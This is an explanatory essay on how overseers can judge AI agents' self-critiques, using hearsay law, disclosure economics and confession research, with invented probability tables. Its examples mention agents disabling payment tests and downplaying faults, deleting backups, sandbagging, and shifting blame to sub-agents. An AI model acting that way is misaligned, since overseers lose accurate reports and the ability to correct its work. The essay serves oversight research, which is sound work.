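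Some courts used to consider only the circumstances of the statement and ignore independent evidence about whether it was true. *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* summarises the amendment that ended this practice. If a stranger confesses to a crime for which someone else is on trial, the judge must consider when the stranger spoke, how spontaneously, and with what motives. The judge must also consider outside evidence that supports or undermines the confession, such as whether anything places the stranger near the scene.

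The rule's drafters wanted corroboration because they feared fabrication, especially when another person's confession would clear the accused. New Jersey's *2021-2023 Report of the Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence* (2023) counts the state among only six without this requirement. The committee considered adding it after the state's highest court overturned a conviction in a case where the trial judge had kept from the jury a co-defendant's incriminating remarks to his own mother. The committee decided overwhelmingly against requiring corroboration, because jurors can weigh such a statement for themselves and because an uncorroborated confession by someone else may be an accused person's only defence.

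An uncorroborated admission is enough reason for an overseer to check the log, so the instructions should not discourage the model from making one. But the overseer should confirm the fault in the log before blaming the agent or spending resources on a repair.

### Only the damaging part gains credibility

*Williamson* concerned a confession that mixed damaging statements with convenient ones. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted transporting it, but said that it belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he had been told to leave it in a certain dumpster. When an agent prepared to stage the delivery, Harris admitted that he had made up the dumpster story. He later refused to testify, and the trial judge let the agent repeat Harris's whole account to the jury, which convicted Williamson.

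The Supreme Court sent the case back because the exception covers only remarks that individually damage the speaker. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine gave up his only real defence, so it was credible. His claim that Williamson was in charge could have earned him a shorter sentence, and the admission did not make that claim more reliable.

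A self-critique often mixes admissions with claims that favor the agent. Suppose an agent writes, "I switched off three payment tests, but all the customer records are intact." The admission deserves some credit because it contradicts the agent's own earlier report. But an agent might say the records are intact whether or not it was true, so the overseer should check that claim as if it stood alone. Similarly, if an agent admits a small part in a failure and blames a sub-agent for the rest, the overseer still needs evidence for the claim about the sub-agent.

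Some statements sound neutral but damage the speaker. O'Connor's example is "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment", which may not be a confession to a crime but could lead the police to the weapon. An agent that volunteers the location of a log may likewise be helping the overseer find the agent's worst mistake.

Justice Ginsburg, writing for four justices, would have given Harris even less credit. Harris was caught with the drugs, so denial was unlikely to work, and he admitted his involvement while making his own role look small. The PocketOS agent likewise admitted little that its user could not already see. An admission deserves more weight when the model reveals something the overseer would probably not have found.

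A false confession can also corrupt the evidence used to check it. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), a review of interrogation research, describes how this can happen when an innocent suspect confesses, making a conviction more likely. An overseer who plans to seek corroboration can still be misled, because someone who has just read that an agent deleted the backups may interpret an ambiguous log entry as the deletion. For an important decision, the person who checks the log should describe what it contains before reading the admission.

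### What would count as against a model's interest?

The hearsay exception is based on the assumption that the speaker has something to lose and knows it. Harris could go to prison, but it is much less clear what a language model loses when it admits a fault.

Admitting a fault could lead to the model being retrained or withdrawn. That would make the admission against the model's interests only if the model cares about its own continuation, which an overseer usually has no way to establish. If graders marked the model down in training whenever it admitted a fault, an admission also goes against a habit that training built up. This makes the admission more credible, whether or not the model has any interests.

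Training that rewards confession removes this kind of penalty. O'Connor made a similar distinction when she wrote that an arrested accomplice's confession may be admissible if it is truly damaging, "rather than merely attempts to shift blame or curry favor". A model that learned to confess because a judge rewarded confessions in training may also be currying favour. Its admissions can still be accurate, because the method Barak and colleagues describe rewards honesty, not admissions as such. But the reader must rely on the quality of the training, because the admission no longer carries a penalty that would make it more credible.

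An overseer can mostly avoid the question of the model's interests by measuring how often the model reports a serious fault when there is none. The overseer can give the model 100 sound pieces of work and count the false admissions. Courts can't run such a test on a suspect, so they have to infer from motives how likely a false admission is. The table applies three invented sets of rates to tasks with a 10% chance of a serious fault before the critique is considered.

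| How training treated admissions | Serious faults reported | False alarms | Chance of a fault after an admission | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged them | 20% | 0.5% | 82% | 8.2% |
| Had little effect on them | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded them too freely | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |

The model in the first row rarely reports a fault, so the faults it does report are convincing, but a clean report from it is weak evidence that no fault exists. The model in the last row reports faults so often that each one is weak evidence of a real fault, though its clean reports are the most reassuring of the three. A developer that rewards only accurate reports may be able to increase the share of real faults the model reports without increasing false alarms, which would make both kinds of report more informative.

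### What to infer from silence

A critique may also leave a subject out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a reader can force someone to disclose everything by assuming the worst about whatever is missing.

Imagine five companies whose coding agents took the same independent test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each company can publish its certificate or say nothing, but it cannot forge one. If all five kept quiet, a buyer would assume that each agent had the average score of 3, so the company with a 5 would publish. The buyer would then know that the silent companies average 2.5, so the company with a 4 would publish too. That lowers the average of the silent companies to 2, so the company with a 3 publishes. The company with a 2 then publishes to avoid being taken for a 1. Only the worst company has nothing to gain from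 publishing, and the buyer can work out its score from its silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on several assumptions:

- Every company has a score, and the buyer knows this.
- Publishing is free, and the buyer can verify what a company publishes.
- The companies and the buyer agree about which scores are better.
- The buyer treats silence with full suspicion, and the companies expect this.

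Self-critique breaks most of the assumptions that would let a reader treat silence as a sign of concealment. A model that has not detected a fault cannot disclose it, so its silence may not mean it is hiding anything, just as a company may lack a certificate because it never took the test. The reader often cannot verify the claim "I found no serious faults." The model may also be unable to predict how the reader will interpret an omission.

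People are also not suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas full unravelling would have brought nearly all of it out. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen. Senders expected this and withheld information because of it. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

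Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Most overseers don't get it either, because nobody tells them afterwards what a critique left out. They should therefore decide how to treat omissions before they read the critique. A practical rule is to list the facts that approval depends on and assume each is unfavourable until the critique includes a record showing otherwise. If an agent was supposed to copy 12,000 customer records and its critique omits how many arrived, the engineer should proceed as if some are missing.

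This rule restores some of the missing assumptions. The agent can find the number in the new database, and the engineer can easily verify it. The rule would work badly for open questions, such as whether the program has any undiscovered security faults. No agent could establish that, and an overseer who assumed the worst would never approve anything.

### When a small admission hides a large fault

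A partial admission can be harder to interpret than silence, because it looks like candour. *I cheated, but only a little* (Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi, 2014) studied people who were given the chance to cheat and then confess. Many confessed to only part of their cheating, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. People confessed partially because they expected a partial confession to be more believable than none, and it was.

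People who confessed in part did not foresee that it would make them feel worse than confessing fully or not at all. Peer and colleagues found the same bad feelings in a laboratory and in a study of everyday confessions. Those feelings may discourage some people from confessing in part again, but an overseer has no reason to expect them to restrain a model. A partial confession gains credibility because of how readers judge it, so the gain could occur whoever writes it.

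Suppose the critic that reports 60% of serious faults gives two kinds of clean report, some that list only small faults and others that list nothing.

| What the critique reports | Tasks with a serious fault (of 100) | Tasks without one (of 900) | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious fault | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Small faults only | 25 | 135 | 16% |
| Nothing | 15 | 720 | 2% |

On these invented figures, a critique that admits only small faults should make the overseer more worried, since 16% is above the starting chance of 10%. The overseer would need to measure whether a real model follows this pattern, because a model that is merely thorough might list small faults in sound work just as often. Still, the table shows why the overseer should not treat a list of minor faults as proof that the model has been frank about everything else.

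The overseer should check whether each admission is complete as well as true. If an agent admits that it switched off "a payment test", the overseer can confirm that in the log, but may find three by counting the disabled tests. The agent's stated reason for a fault should be checked just as carefully, since confessions in OpenAI's sandbagging test often left out the motive.

### Why a warning about bias is not enough

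An organisation that publishes a self-critique may add a notice that the model under review helped write it. Readers need to know this, but research on human advisers suggests the notice may not protect them and could even do harm.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. In one task, advisers suggested a value for a jar of coins to someone who had to estimate it, and they earned more if that person guessed too high. When advisers had to disclose this arrangement, the people they advised generally did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased.

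*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on two explanations for the extra bias. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate on purpose because they expect the other person to discount their advice. Later work by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain described another problem. After a disclosure, people felt pressure to follow the advice because refusing would suggest that they distrusted the adviser.

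*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes other studies that had different results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it helped when those people could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped in medical settings, where professional norms put the patient first. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again and agreed with the original warning that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, adding that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

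Cain and Banker argue that the favourable experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie, and the feedback often exposed it. In the earlier experiments the range was broad, so an adviser could plausibly have believed a high figure. Church and Kuang acknowledge that in their experiment bad advice was always punished if the recipient requested punishment, which is rarely true elsewhere. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the designs do differ, which would explain why the results diverge.

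The distinction applies well to self-critique. "I copied 11,660 records" is like advice with a narrow range, because one query can show that it is false, whereas "The remaining issues are minor" is like advice with a broad range, because a lenient model and an honest one could both write it. A notice about who wrote the critique should help most when the claims are specific and someone checks them. It will help little when the reader has only a general assessment.

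These experiments involved people, and moral licensing may have no counterpart in a language model. But the reader of a self-critique is usually a person, so the reader's half of the problem remains. Cain and Banker cite research in which a number influenced people's estimates even after a clear warning that it was random. Similarly, an overseer who knows that a model tends to be lenient may still start from its verdict and adjust too little. Overseers can reduce this effect by writing down their own estimate of the chance of a serious fault before they read the critique, then revising it using the critic's measured rates instead of guessing how much to discount the critique.

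An overseer can test whether an agent softens its criticism when it knows readers will be warned about its possible bias. The overseer can have the agent criticise 50 pieces of faulty work after telling it about the warning, and another 50 similar pieces without telling it. If the agent describes the faults more mildly in the first set, knowing about the warning is making its critiques worse, and the overseer should add the warning after the agent has finished writing.

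### Match the safeguards to the use

How reliable a critique needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that an undetected serious fault would cost a company $15,000 and that an independent check costs $1,000 and always finds such a fault. After a clean report from the critic that reports 60% of serious faults, the expected loss from skipping the check is 4.5% of $15,000, or about $670, so the company can reasonably skip it. After a clean report from the reticent critic, the expected loss is about $1,430, so the company should pay for the check. The two reports might be identical, so a company that has not measured its critic cannot tell which decision is right.

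If the fault could cost $1 million, the company should pay for the check in both cases. Even after a clean report from the better critic, the expected loss is about $45,000.

The table sets out minimum safeguards for four uses of a self-critique. Each use also needs the safeguards in the rows above it.

| Use of the self-critique | What could go wrong | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A list of leads | Someone wastes time on false alarms, or treats the list as complete | A record cited for each lead; a person who checks it before acting; no conclusion from what the list omits |
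| A draft for a human | The model's order, emphasis and wording hide the worst fault | A writer who reads the main records before the draft and can add, reorder and restore; a saved copy of the model's original |
| One item of evidence | The overseer gives an admission or a clean report the wrong weight | A review in a new conversation; measured rates of missed faults and false alarms on similar work, including the model's own real mistakes; at least one other source of evidence that does not come from the model |
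| The sole ground for approval of a particular task | A missed fault goes straight into use | A fault that would be cheap to repair and could not seriously harm anyone; a low measured rate of missed faults; a record for every fact on which approval depends; independent checks of a random share of approved work; a tested way to undo the decision |
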